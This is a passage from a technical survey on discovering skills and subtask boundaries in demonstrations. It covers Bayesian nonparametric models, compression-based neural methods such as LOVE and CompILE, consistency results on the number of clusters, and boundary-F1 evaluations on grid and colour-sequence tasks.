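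The reuse rule now applies within each row. Every time step counts as a transition, even if the skill stays the same. If n_i transitions so far have started from skill i, and n_ij of them led to skill j, the next one from i leads to j with probability (n_ij + αβ_j)/(n_i + α). Skills that are common in other rows tend to have a larger β_j, so they start with a higher probability in every row.

A time step may last only a tenth of a second, so most steps should continue the current skill, but the formula doesn't favour staying. Suppose α = 1 and four skills each have β = 0.25. Before any data, every transition takes 2 bits to encode, so jumping to another skill for one step and back takes as many bits as staying. The sticky HDP-HMM adds an extra weight κ to staying. With κ = 9, staying has probability 9.25/10 and takes 0.11 bits, while moving to a particular other skill takes 5.3. A one-step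 detour therefore adds about 10 bits compared with staying, so it has to improve the fit by at least that much.

Even with this bias, a skill is equally likely to end at the next step however long it has lasted. Semi-Markov versions instead give each skill its own distribution of durations. Tanwani and Calinon use a Gaussian for this distribution.

### A subset of skills for each demonstration

Different demonstrations need not contain the same skills. Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *Joint modeling of multiple time series via the beta process*, worked with recordings of people exercising, where one person may alternate between running and walking and another between running and jumping. Their model, the beta-process autoregressive hidden Markov model, generates a set of recordings in four steps:

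1. Draw an inclusion probability for each of infinitely many skills. The beta process makes these probabilities add up to a finite number, so only a few are large.
2. For each recording, toss a coin for every skill, weighted by its inclusion probability. The heads are the skills available in that recording.
3. Draw the recording's own transition probabilities among its available skills, with extra weight κ on staying.
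4. At each time step, draw the next skill from these probabilities, and then the next body position from that skill's model of movement.

This prior also has a reuse rule, the Indian buffet process. The first recording uses a random number of skills with mean α. Recording i uses each existing skill k with probability m_k/i, where m_k is the number of earlier recordings that used it, and adds a random number of new skills with mean α/i. For the sixth recording, including a skill takes 0.58 bits if four of the first five recordings used it and 2.58 bits if only one did. Because the rule counts recordings rather than time steps, repeating a movement fifty times in one person's session makes it no more likely to appear in anyone else's than doing it once.

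### Working back from the recordings

Inference runs these steps in reverse, from the recordings to the skills. Fox and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some explanation of the data and keeps making random revisions. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, each explanation appears as often as its posterior probability warrants. In each round, the sampler

- draws new movement parameters for each skill, given the time steps currently assigned to it;
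- considers adding or removing each shared skill in each recording;
- redraws the whole segmentation of each recording;
- proposes creating or deleting a skill that only one recording uses;
- proposes splitting one skill into two, or merging two into one.

To decide whether a recording should include a skill, the sampler uses dynamic programming to add up the probabilities of all the segmentations that the available skills allow. Xu and colleagues use a similar method to find the fewest phrases that cover a sequence, but they take a minimum instead of a sum. The computation grows with the length of the recording and the square of the number of available skills.

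A poor sampler can find too few skills even when a larger number has higher posterior probability, because new skills are hard to create. Fox and colleagues describe each body position by 12 measurements, so a skill in the simplest version of their model has 222 parameters. An earlier sampler drew the parameters of a proposed skill at random from the prior. Such a skill hardly ever explained the data better than the skills already fitted to it, so the sampler rejected nearly all of these proposals. The newer sampler bases its proposals on stretches of the recordings.

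### What counts as one skill

The priors specify only how often skills recur. The likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed movement when a particular skill is active, determines what a skill is.

For Fox and colleagues, a skill is a linear motion regime. In the simplest version, the next body position is a fixed matrix times the current position, plus Gaussian noise:

y_t = A_k y_(t−1) + e_t.

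Tanwani and Calinon note that Niekum and colleagues later used the same model to learn from unstructured robot demonstrations. Under this likelihood, pushing a drawer shut and pushing a box across a table may be one skill if the arm moves the same way, while a single reach may become two if the arm speeds up and then slows down in a way that one matrix cannot describe.

The likelihood also determines most of the bits needed to describe a skill. By the rough approximation (k/2) log₂ n, fitting 222 parameters to 1,000 time steps takes about 1,100 bits, far more than the few bits that the reuse rule adds for a new skill. A model with simpler skills would usually need more of them, with fewer bits for each.

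*Nonparametric Bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning* (Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris, 2015) defines a skill by a reward function and assumes that the demonstrator is optimising it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain observed behaviour. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Moving a gripper to a drawer handle can then be one skill whether it takes three steps or eight, because the goal is the same.

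This definition is closer to what people usually mean by a subtask, but it has its own ambiguity. Suppose someone walks through a door to the far corner of the next room. A single reward at the corner can explain the whole walk, but so can a reward at the door followed by one at the corner, if the door is on the shortest route. Both explanations give the actions nearly the same probability, so the prior will usually favour the single reward, even if the person planned to reach the door first.

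A task that ends where it began needs more than one goal. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the rewards to simple ones that people can read as subgoals, and report that their method handles such cyclic tasks, which would break earlier algorithms. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) starts from segments and rewards of this kind, then uses the inferred trajectories to learn where each skill can start and where it should stop, which an agent needs in order to use the skills.

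A skill can also be a neural network that chooses actions, as in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022). Another network, shared by all the skills, gives the probability that the current skill stops in the current state. When a skill stops, the model draws the next one from a single list of probabilities with a stick-breaking prior.

An infinite list would require infinitely many networks, so researchers usually truncate it at K skills. Villecroze and colleagues point out that a fixed truncation amounts to an ordinary prior over K skills, so the model is no longer nonparametric. They let K grow during training instead. At regular intervals, the program calculates the share of time steps for which each skill best explains the action. It adds a skill only if every existing one has a share of at least δ/K, where δ is a constant below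 1. In early experiments the model sometimes settled on too few skills, so they also add a term that rewards using all the skills equally, and reduce its weight as training goes on.

In the test task, the agent sees a message at the start and must repeat it four steps later. Each possible message needs its own skill, because the agent has no other memory. The program found enough skills and at most one too many, as expected from a growth rule that stops once one skill is nearly idle. Performance was significantly worse without the term for equal use.

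All the skills are equally common in this task, which suits both the growth rule and the extra term, but real subtasks can be brief or rare. If pressing a button takes up less than δ/K of the recorded time, a skill for pressing the button would stop K from growing, even if another skill still combined two different subtasks. The final number of skills therefore depends on the growth rule and the extra term as well as the prior.

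### A fixed charge per skill

Sampling is slow, and there is a shortcut that shows clearly what the prior does. It is called small-variance asymptotics, and Tanwani and Calinon apply it to robot demonstrations. Suppose each skill is a cluster of positions around a centre μ_k, with the same noise variance σ² for all skills. Set α = exp(−λ/2σ²), so that new skills become less likely as the noise shrinks. The negative log posterior is then

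(1/2σ²) Σ_t ‖y_t − μ_(z_t)‖² + (λ/2σ²) K + other terms.

Multiply by 2σ² and let σ² go to zero. The other terms vanish, leaving

Σ_t ‖y_t − μ_(z_t)‖² + λK.

The result is a fitting error plus a fixed penalty λ for each skill, much like the formula in SKILLS. Popular skills no longer have an advantage, because n_k no longer appears in the formula. The corresponding algorithm assigns each new point to the nearest centre, unless the squared distance to that centre exceeds λ, in which case the point starts a new skill.

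Suppose a gripper's recorded positions along a rail are 0, 1, 10 and 11 centimetres. One cluster has a squared error of 101, two clusters have 1, three have 0.5 and four have none. With a penalty of λ per cluster, the totals are 101 + λ, 1 + 2λ, 0.5 + 3λ and 4λ, so two clusters are best for any λ between 0.5 and 100. But λ is in units of squared length, and switching to millimetres would multiply the squared errors by 100. If λ stayed at 40, the best number of clusters would change from two to four.

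More data has a similar effect. If every position occurs m times, the fitting error grows m-fold while the penalty per cluster stays the same. With λ = 50, four clusters give the lowest total once m exceeds 100, although the recordings still contain the same four positions.

Tanwani and Calinon use a richer version for an operator who guides a robot remotely. It describes each skill by a flat subspace and adds a second penalty, applied to each dimension of the subspace, so a more complex skill gets a larger penalty. The program updates the skills after every data point and can then discard the point. The number of skills adapts to the data, but the user still chooses the two penalties.

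### Does the number settle on the right answer?

A Dirichlet process mixture uses the reuse rule to sort independent data points into clusters. Statisticians have applied Grünwald's sanity check, consistency, to the number of clusters. They asked whether the posterior settles on the true number of components as the data accumulate, provided that number is fixed.

A Dirichlet process mixture need not find the correct number of groups, even with unlimited data. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) considers n points from one normal distribution, with α = 1. The reuse rule gives the correct grouping, with all points together, a probability of 1/n. A grouping that splits off one particular point has probability 1/(n(n − 1)), but there are n such groupings, so their combined probability is 1/(n − 1), slightly more than that of the correct one.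 Splitting off a point also worsens the fit by at most about half a bit when n is large.

More data doesn't help, because neither quantity shrinks as n grows. This argument alone shows that the probability of one cluster can't settle above 0.74. Miller and Harrison also account for larger splits and prove that the probability goes to zero.

Each single split takes log₂(n − 1) more bits to encode than the correct grouping. The problem arises from adding up many groupings that are each a little worse. A two-part code counts only the grouping with the shortest code, so having many worse groupings does not shorten the description.

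Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extend the result to many kinds of data and a broader family of priors. Sampled groupings typically contain the real clusters plus a few tiny extra ones. They describe counting clusters this way as a misapplication of Dirichlet process mixtures, which are excellent at estimating the overall distribution of the data. A tiny extra cluster hardly changes that distribution. Similarly, a set of skills can be good for imitation and still contain the wrong number of subtasks.

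### Repairs, and a harder problem

One fix is to put a prior directly on the number of components. The posterior then converges to the true number, provided that the component distributions have the right form. Another is to learn α from the data by giving it a prior, as many users already do. Ascolani and Lijoi (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that this can restore consistency for a class of finite mixtures, but their result applies in the limit of unlimited data. Chaumeny and colleagues used a prior on α, and their Dirichlet process mixtures still tended to find too many clusters in samples of 10,000 points.

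A third approach keeps the model and corrects its output afterwards. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the negative result to a still wider class of priors, and points to a procedure that merges similar clusters and removes very small ones. Miller and Harrison object that ignoring tiny clusters abandons the model without a clear alternative to justify the result. Removing small clusters may also discard a real subtask that the demonstrator seldom needed.

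Chaumeny and colleagues tested several methods for condensing all the sampled groupings into one representative grouping. Their data had four clusters, the smallest with only 1 per cent of the points. Two of the methods found exactly four clusters in all 50 datasets of 10,000 points. Others did far worse, and on one dataset a common method returned 161. Extra clusters are therefore manageable when the model has the right form, but the reported number can depend heavily on which summary method is used after inference.

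A model of the wrong form causes more trouble. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied models with a prior on the number of components, the first of the repairs above. They prove that if the component distributions are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate, because the mixture can approximate the true distribution ever more closely by using more components. In one simulation, this happened when only 1 per cent of the points came from a different kind of distribution. On gene measurements from mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of cell types with 100 cells, but found more and more types as the number of cells grew.

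Setting a maximum doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues show that the posterior then typically concentrates at the maximum, so a user who allows 20 skills may get 20 back. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) report in *Power Posteriors Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* that giving the data less weight, by raising the likelihood to a power below 1, doesn't reliably solve it either. The summaries that worked so well for Chaumeny and colleagues also failed when the fitted model could not represent a tilted cluster. The best summary usually found seven clusters instead of four, because it took four components to cover the tilted one.

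Human movement is never exactly linear with Gaussian noise, so models of demonstrations are always somewhat wrong. A curved reach is like the tilted cluster, and a linear model may divide it into several nearly straight pieces. These pieces give a shorter description of the recording than one badly fitting skill would, and they correspond to real features of the movement, but the demonstrator may have thought of it as one reach.

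The theorems are about mixtures of independent points, so they don't strictly apply to the HDP-HMM or the beta-process model, where the order of the data matters and a bias toward staying in the current skill makes very short segments unlikely. That bias gives some protection against stray single-step skills, but much less against extra skills caused by a wrong likelihood, because a piece of a curved reach can last long enough for its better fit to outweigh the penalty for the extra transitions.

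Someone who records more and more household tasks will keep showing new skills, so a prior that expects the number of skills to grow suits that case. With repeated recordings of one task, the number should level off. Researchers can check this as Cai and colleagues did with the brain cells, by fitting the model to larger and larger subsets of the data. If the number of skills keeps rising while the task stays the same, the additional skills probably describe the shape of the movements rather than further subtasks.

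## How do neural latent-variable models trade accuracy against code length?

A neural network can represent almost any behaviour, so it can represent a curved reach as one skill, where a linear model would split it into several. It could also represent a whole demonstration as one skill. Good predictions therefore do little to narrow down the division into subtasks, which depends mostly on what else the training objective penalises.

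### The shared model

Most neural methods for finding skills assume that demonstrations arise in roughly the same way. They represent the demonstrator's choices with latent variables, which are quantities that the recording does not contain. At each time step:

1. A boundary variable m is 1 if a new skill starts and 0 if the current one continues. It is always 1 at the first step.
2. If m = 1, the model draws a skill z. If m = 0, it copies z from the previous step.
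3. A policy network takes the current state and the skill z, and gives a probability for each action.

Because the policy sees the state, a skill can adapt its actions to each situation.

Training requires the probability of the recorded actions, which is a sum over every combination of boundaries and skills. With ten skills and only twelve time steps, there are already almost 3 trillion combinations. Many methods avoid this sum by training a second network, q, which looks at the recording and guesses the boundaries and skills. Whatever it guesses,

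log p(actions | states) ≥ E_q[log p(actions | states, z, m)] − KL(q ‖ p).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and training raises it by adjusting both networks. Its first term measures how well the policy predicts the actions, given the inferred skills. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from the prior p, the model's distribution over skills and boundaries before it is given the demonstrator's actions. The two sides are equal when q is the posterior distribution.

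Reversing the signs in the bound gives a code length. The first term becomes the number of bits needed to encode the actions once the recipient knows the skills, and the KL term is the number of bits needed to encode the skills. Jiang and colleagues caution that an efficient code need not contain useful skills. Their example is a latent variable with as many dimensions as the data, where the code could still be efficient but the network would have no incentive to find any structure.

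### Three models that maximise likelihood

*Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options* (Fox, Stoica and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method called DDO. (This is a different Fox from the one who developed the beta-process model.) Each skill has a policy and a stopping rule, which gives the probability that the skill ends in the state just reached. When a skill ends, a high-level policy picks the next one. The user sets the number of skills.

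DDO doesn't need the lower bound, because only the current skill carries over from one step to the next and dynamic programming can therefore add up all the combinations exactly. For every time step and skill, the algorithm calculates the probability that the skill is active, that it has just started and that it will continue. It then trains each skill's policy mainly on the actions taken while that skill was probably active. The same procedure can build further levels of skills. In a grid of rooms, DDO first learned four skills that moved the agent up, down or sideways between rooms, and then combined them into four larger skills that each led to a particular room.

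However, likelihood gives DDO no reason to prefer long skills to single actions.

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) dealt with this by adding information about how long skills last. It draws a duration when a skill starts instead of deciding at every step whether to stop, as Villecroze and colleagues explain. The duration comes from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, and all skills are equally likely. Kipf and colleagues chose this prior partly to discourage both one-step segments and a single segment covering the whole demonstration.

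The XY demonstrations show how strongly λ can influence the result. Ignoring a small adjustment for the end of the recording, the durations cost:

| Division | λ = 4 | λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Three segments of four actions | 7.1 bits | 22.7 bits |
| One segment of twelve actions | 10.6 bits | 3.1 bits |

With λ = 4 the prior favours segments the length of X and Y, and with λ = 12 it favours whole demonstrations, so by choosing λ the user effectively specifies how long a subtask should be.

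CompILE segments a demonstration by finding the end of the first segment, summarising that segment as a skill, hiding the segment and repeating the process on the remainder. During training, a time step can belong partly to two segments, so boundaries can move gradually. The user must set M, the maximum number of segments. Segments may be empty, so M need not be exact, but Kipf and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the correct number is a form of weak supervision. Jiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that CompILE needs to know how many skills each demonstration contains.

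Kim, Ahn and Bengio designed Variational Temporal Abstraction (VTA, 2019) for sequences without actions, such as video. The model infers at every step whether a new segment begins, and is trained on the lower bound. Its original prior limited the number and length of segments. Jiang and colleagues removed these limits when they adapted the model to demonstrations, because they did not want to assume that the user knows them in advance.

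### Paying only at the boundaries

Learning Options via Compression (LOVE), by Jiang and colleagues, builds on VTA. It replaces VTA's limits on segments with a penalty on the number of bits needed to encode skills.

Suppose a recipient already has the policy and the stopping rule, and can follow how the state changes as a skill runs. To reproduce a demonstration, the recipient needs only the name of each new skill, because the stopping rule determines when the next one is due. Under a prior p, naming skill z takes −log₂ p(z) bits, so the average cost per demonstration is

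E[Σ_t m_t × (−log₂ p(z_t))].

The factor m_t removes every step at which the current skill continues, whereas a method that compresses the latent variable at every step can count the bits for the same skill many times.

The next step is to find the best prior. Let c_k be the average number of times that skill k starts in a demonstration, and let n_s be the sum of these numbers, which is the average number of skills per demonstration. The cost is then −Σ c_k log₂ p(k). If p*(k) = c_k/n_s is the share of choices that go to skill k, this equals

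n_s × [H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)].

H is the entropy, the average number of bits per name under the best possible code. The KL term is never negative, and is zero only if p = p*. The best prior therefore matches how often the skills occur, and the cost becomes

n_s × H(z).

Using fewer skills per demonstration shortens the code, and so does using a few skills much more often than the others. Some skills may never be used, and LOVE discards those before an agent starts on a new task.

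A model that used one skill for everything would have an entropy of zero, however badly it predicted the actions. LOVE therefore minimises n_s × H(z) subject to a limit on the negative ELBO. Jiang and colleagues recommend setting the limit slightly above the value the model reaches without compression, for example 5 per cent higher. The program applies the limit by giving the code length more weight while the model is within it and less when it is not. In their grid experiments, Jiang and colleagues dropped the KL term from the ELBO because including it often left the model unable to reproduce the actions.

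Too much weight on compression can sacrifice accuracy. On sequences of coloured frames, LOVE occasionally reconstructed the frames imperfectly and so reached a lower code length than the best accurate encoding. At the other extreme, training tends to get stuck on one-step skills once it finds them, even though their code length is high, so in the grid experiments LOVE required every skill to last at least three steps during training.

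The XY demonstrations provide a simple test of the new term:

| Division | Skills per demonstration, n_s | Entropy, H(z) | n_s × H(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action by action | 12 | 2.00 bits | 23.9 bits |
| X and Y as skills | 3 | 0.99 bits | 2.97 bits |
| One skill per demonstration | 1 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

The term easily rejects single actions, but it prefers one skill per demonstration to the demonstrator's two routines.

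### The missing length of the model

This happens because n_s × H(z) measures only the second part of a two-part code. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that LOVE minimises the length of the message but not the length of the model needed to read it. In the XY example, the definitions took 30 bits for X and Y and 117 bits for three whole demonstrations. When these are added to the bits needed to name the skills in all three demonstrations, X and Y have the shortest total, at about 39 bits, compared with about 72 for single actions and about 122 for whole demonstrations.

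Calculating the description length of a neural network is much harder than counting the symbols in a string. Jiang and colleagues leave the problem for future work and point to implicit regularisation, the tendency of network training to find simple solutions without an explicit penalty for complexity. The variety of the demonstrations and the limited number of skills in their set-up could also help.

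Variety in the demonstrations is not enough to make the code length favour X and Y. Suppose the demonstrations contain all eight possible sequences of three routines, equally often. Naming a whole demonstration then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and naming its three routines separately takes 3 × 1 = 3 bits, so the two choices tie. More generally, the entropy of a sequence is never greater than the sum of the entropies of its parts. If every demonstration contains the same number of skills, n_s × H(z) can therefore never favour those skills over one skill for each distinct demonstration.

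A limit on the number of skills rules out many of these large libraries. LOVE had ten skills available in the grid experiments, too few to give each of 2,000 varied demonstrations its own. But solutions within the limit can tie on code length. In the colour sequences, encoding six patterns with three skills, one for each colour, takes 6 × 1.52 = 9.1 bits. Using nine skills, one for each ordered pair of patterns, takes the same 3 × 3.04 = 9.1 bits. LOVE had ten skills here too, so both solutions were possible. It mostly found the single patterns, so the rest of the objective or the training process must have determined the result.

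The limit also doesn't prevent a single skill from doing everything. In the grid experiments, each demonstration had a random layout of objects and walls, which the policy could see. A large enough network could in principle memorise the route for every layout. One skill would then reproduce all 2,000 demonstrations with a code length of zero bits, because the memorised routes would be part of the model. Only implicit regularisation works against this, helped by the large number of layouts to memorise. LOVE did not collapse in this way and learned skills that moved to an object and picked it up, but the code length alone doesn't explain why it didn't merge them into one skill.

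### Maximising information instead

Another group of methods rewards the skills for carrying information. The mutual information between a skill z and a trajectory τ is

I(z; τ) = H(z) − H(z | τ).

The first term is large when the model uses many skills about equally often. The second term is small when an observer can tell from the behaviour which skill is active. Methods that maximise this information therefore push H(z) up, while LOVE pushes it down.

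Directed-Info GAIL (Sharma et al., 2018) belongs to this group. It uses adversarial imitation, in which a policy learns to produce behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. It also adds a reward for directed information, which counts only what the trajectory so far reveals about the current subtask. Kipf and colleagues point out a practical drawback of adversarial imitation, which is that the policy must be able to act in the environment during training, whereas CompILE needs only recordings.

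An information reward guards against a policy that imitates well but ignores z, such as the single skill that memorises every layout. That skill has zero code length and zero information. But maximising information can favour skills that are too small. In the XY example, each segment determines its skill, so the information per segment is H(z), which is 2.00 bits for single actions, 1.58 for whole demonstrations and 0.99 for X and Y. Ranking by information alone would therefore put single actions first and the demonstrator's routines last. Neither code length nor information picks out X and Y without some further restriction on what a skill can be.

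### What compressibility does for learning

n_s × H(z) may still measure something useful even if it is only part of a description length. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) connects it to how fast an agent can learn in tasks where actions have predictable results and the only reward comes at the goal.

Their measure of how hard it is to learn from experience is

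number of available actions × average length of the shortest solution.

The agent has to learn about every action in each state, and knowledge of the reward spreads backwards from the goal one step at a time. Skills shorten the solutions but add to the available actions. If the three XY demonstrations were the solutions to three tasks, the difficulty (the number of actions times the solution length) would be 4 × 12 = 48 without skills. Adding X and Y as skills reduces it to 6 × 3 = 18, and adding the three whole demonstrations instead reduces it to 7 × 1 = 7.

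Unlike LOVE's term, this measure penalises a growing library. Suppose the tasks cover every possible sequence of X and Y of a given length. With three routines per task, using X and Y as the skills gives a difficulty of 18, while using a separate skill for each whole task gives 12. With five routines per task, there are 32 sequences, and the difficulties are 30 and 36 respectively. Reusable skills therefore give a lower difficulty only when the tasks combine them in enough different ways.

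The main theorem sets a limit on how much skills can help. Write A₀ for the number of original actions and A₊ for the number after adding skills. Then

difficulty with skills / difficulty without ≥ (A₊ log A₀)/(A₀ log A₊) × incompressibility.

Incompressibility is roughly the number of bits needed to identify a solution, divided by the number needed to spell it out action by action. It is close to 1 when solutions look like random strings. Adding two skills to four actions makes the first factor 1.16, so the skills cannot make learning easier if the incompressibility is above 0.86. The theorem gives only a lower bound, so low incompressibility makes it possible for skills to help but doesn't guarantee it.

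Li and colleagues tested the idea on four tasks, using skills from LOVE. The last column gives the number of steps an agent needed to learn each task with these skills, as a share of the number it needed without them.

| Task | Incompressibility | Steps needed with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Walking around a cliff in a grid | 0.00 | 0.0007% |
| Collecting two objects in a grid | 0.15 | 0.023% |
| Sliding 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 64% |
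| 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube | 0.81 | 73% |

The order fits the theory, although there are only four tasks. The cliff task also shows why a large benefit need not come from finding subtasks. The agent always starts in the same place, so one fixed route solves the task. LEMMA, another compression method that Li and colleagues used, found exactly one skill there, the complete route from start to goal.

They also derive LOVE's objective from their theorem. Minimising the bound amounts to minimising

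(A₊ / log A₊) × H(solutions),

where H(solutions) is the entropy of the shortest solutions after the agent has rewritten them with the skills. If the user fixes the number of skills, the first factor is constant and drops out. Treating the skills within a solution as independent choices then turns H(solutions) into roughly n_s × H(z).

The first step removes the penalty for a large library, which is harmless only if the user has chosen a suitable number of skills. The second step also affects the ranking. If skills are fixed strings, three different demonstrations remain different however we divide them. The exact entropy H(solutions) is therefore 1.58 bits for all three divisions in the XY example and cannot be used to rank them. The differences between 23.9, 2.97 and 1.58 bits come entirely from the approximation. Skills that react to the state can lower the exact entropy, because the same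 sequence of skills may solve several tasks. In the extreme case, a single skill that solves everything has an incompressibility of zero.

The theory therefore supports using code length to predict roughly which skills will speed up learning on similar tasks, which was the purpose of LOVE, but not to infer the demonstrator's plan.

### Training the policy first

In LOVE, the policy and the division into skills are learned together, so the policy can take on more of the task without adding to the code length. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) learned the two in separate stages in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They first trained a network to predict demonstrations one action at a time, then froze its weights and looked for skills that could steer it.

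The demonstrations came from agents that visited coloured cells in a set order, either in a grid or as a simulated four-legged robot. Each environment had 16 training tasks, each combining three subgoals from a set of four. The network received no information about the task or its subgoals, but in the grid, a linear classifier could partly recover the current subgoal from the network's activations.

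The second stage adds a controller that changes these activations. At each time step:

1. An encoder that has seen the whole recording proposes a code z̃_t.
2. A gate β_t between 0 and 1 mixes the proposal with the previous code: z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1).
3. A decoder turns z_t into a matrix U_t, and the controller adds U_t e_t to the activations e_t in the middle of the network.

When the gate is near 0, the previous code stays in place, just as a skill continues when m = 0. The controller learns by minimising

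prediction error + α × KL(proposed code ‖ prior).

The objective doesn't penalise opening the gate, but while the gate is closed the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can leave it at the prior without adding to the code length. Most of the code length comes from the moments when the code changes, much as in LOVE. After training, the gate was nearly always either open or closed, and it opened when the agent moved on to a new subgoal.

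Kobayashi and colleagues examined the trade-off with a rate–distortion curve. The rate is the KL term, which measures how much information the codes carry, and the distortion is the error in predicting actions. Varying α traces the lowest distortion at each rate. With the fixed network, the curve had a sharp corner, and at that corner the gate opened when the subgoal changed. When the codes carried slightly less information than at the corner, the predictions became much worse.

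A corner like this makes the result less sensitive to α. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a single code for the whole demonstration has rate 4 and distortion 30, a code for each subgoal has rate 6 and distortion 10, and more frequent switching has rate 16 and distortion 9. Minimising distortion + α × rate then selects the subgoals for any α between 0.1 and 10. On a smooth curve, each change in α would select a slightly different solution.

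The corner disappeared when the researchers trained the network and the controller together. For most values of α, the gate opened once at the start and then stayed closed, so one code covered the entire demonstration. Counting bits as LOVE does suggests a reason. If the 16 tasks are equally common, naming the whole task takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The four subgoals occur equally often across the tasks, so naming three of them separately takes 3 × 2 = 6 bits. A network that is still being trained can store the 16 combinations in its weights, where they add nothing to the code length.

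Fixing the network prevents this, which partly makes up for the missing model length. It also fixes the description language, because a short code can then produce only behaviour that the network has already organised in a form the controller can use. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the network had already learned an internal representation aligned with the subgoals by predicting actions. With the fixed network, agents learned new tasks that combined the subgoals in unfamiliar orders, but with joint training their success rate stayed close to zero.

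The codes were less reliable than the boundaries. They affected the robot's behaviour but did not work as dependable commands. When the researchers switched the robot to the code for a particular colour partway through a run, its success rate in reaching that colour rose from 23 to 36 per cent. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent.

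The evidence for the corner also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers drew each curve from a single pretrained network and judged by hand whether the switches lined up with the subgoals. They trained the controller on demonstrations without random mistakes because it worked better with cleaner demonstrations. The task design determined the subgoals. In the grid, each subgoal was a pair of coloured cells that always followed each other, so switching between the two cells had no benefit for the controller, even if a demonstrator would have thought of them as separate subgoals.

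## Do these methods recover subtask boundaries that are already known?

Kobayashi and colleagues judged by hand whether the switches between skills matched the subgoals. Other researchers count how many predicted cuts match the reference boundaries. Precision is the share of predicted cuts that are correct, and recall is the share of reference boundaries the method finds. Boundary F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and runs from 0 to 1. If a recording has two boundaries and a method makes four cuts, two of them correct, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

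What such a score means depends on whether the reference boundaries come from the program that generated the demonstrations or from annotators.

### Sequences built from known patterns

Jiang and colleagues ran the simplest test in 2022, on sequences of coloured frames. Each sequence joins six patterns of three identical frames. They also built a second dataset in which a pattern's colour can depend on the previous pattern. The program that generated the data drew yellow, blue and green equally often, but recoloured a yellow pattern purple if the previous pattern was blue or yellow. Three skills are still enough if one of them can produce yellow or purple frames depending on what came before.

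"Learning Options via Compression" compared LOVE with VTA, which here is the same model trained on likelihood alone. Neither had a minimum skill length, so the compression term was the only difference. The table gives averages over five runs, with code length in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Patterns | Method | Negative ELBO | Precision | Recall | F1 | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
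| Independent | VTA | 2,868 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 7.58 |
| Independent | LOVE | 2,838 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 6.34 |
| History-dependent | VTA | 2,832 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 9.17 |
| History-dependent | LOVE | 2,827 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 6.83 |

Adding the compression term hardly changes the negative ELBO (lower is better), so the fit to the data gives little reason to prefer one segmentation over the other. Compression mainly improved precision, and it made the results more consistent. F1 varied between runs by 0.13 and 0.19 for VTA on the two datasets, but only by 0.02 and 0.03 for LOVE. Likelihood alone sometimes leads to the right patterns, but not reliably.

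A method that cut only at colour changes would find 64 per cent of the boundaries within a sequence in the first dataset, because neighbouring patterns can share a colour. Both methods found more than that, so they detected the regular length of the patterns.

The best accurate code for the first dataset takes about 1.05 nats per pattern, or 6.32 nats for six. LOVE's average of 6.34 is close to this, but its five runs varied by 0.75 nats, so at least one must have been well below 6.32. If all five had been at or above 6.32, an average of 6.34 would have left almost no room for variation. Four runs at 6.7 nats and one at 4.9 would give roughly the reported figures. The runs below 6.32 are the rare ones, mentioned earlier, in which too much weight on compression led to imperfect reconstructions. For example, naming each unbroken stretch of colour only once would take about 4.5 nats, but the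 recipient could not tell a stretch of three frames from one of six.

All the runs in the table used a fixed weight for the compression term. Jiang and colleagues tried five fixed weights between 0.01 and 1 on the history-dependent patterns, and F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so a badly chosen weight was no better than likelihood alone. When the program adjusted the weight automatically to keep the fit within a limit, F1 rose to 0.99 on both datasets. Compression can therefore recover nearly every boundary in short patterns that recur exactly, if the model also has to stay accurate.

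### Fetching objects in a grid

The same researchers ran their second test on the object-collecting grid, where each layout held six objects drawn at random from ten types. In each of the 2,000 demonstrations, a search program guided an agent to three objects in a given order. The methods were not given the list of objects. The reference has one segment for each trip to an object, including the pick-up.

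| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDO | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| VTA | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| DDO, skills of at least three steps | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| VTA, skills of at least three steps | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

A method that cuts after every step gets an F1 of 0.32, since about one step in five ends a trip. LOVE's lead is therefore very large, but the compression term was not the only thing that contributed to it.

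LOVE's minimum skill length of three steps can't by itself explain the result, because adding the same requirement to DDO and VTA raised their F1 by only 0.03 and 0.04. But LOVE may still have needed the minimum to avoid getting stuck on one-step skills.

The researchers also trained each method from three random starting points and kept one model. For LOVE they kept the model with the shortest code, and for the others the one with the best likelihood. This is fair because neither choice uses the reference boundaries. But LOVE's score of 0.92 comes from the best of three attempts by code length, so a single attempt might do worse.

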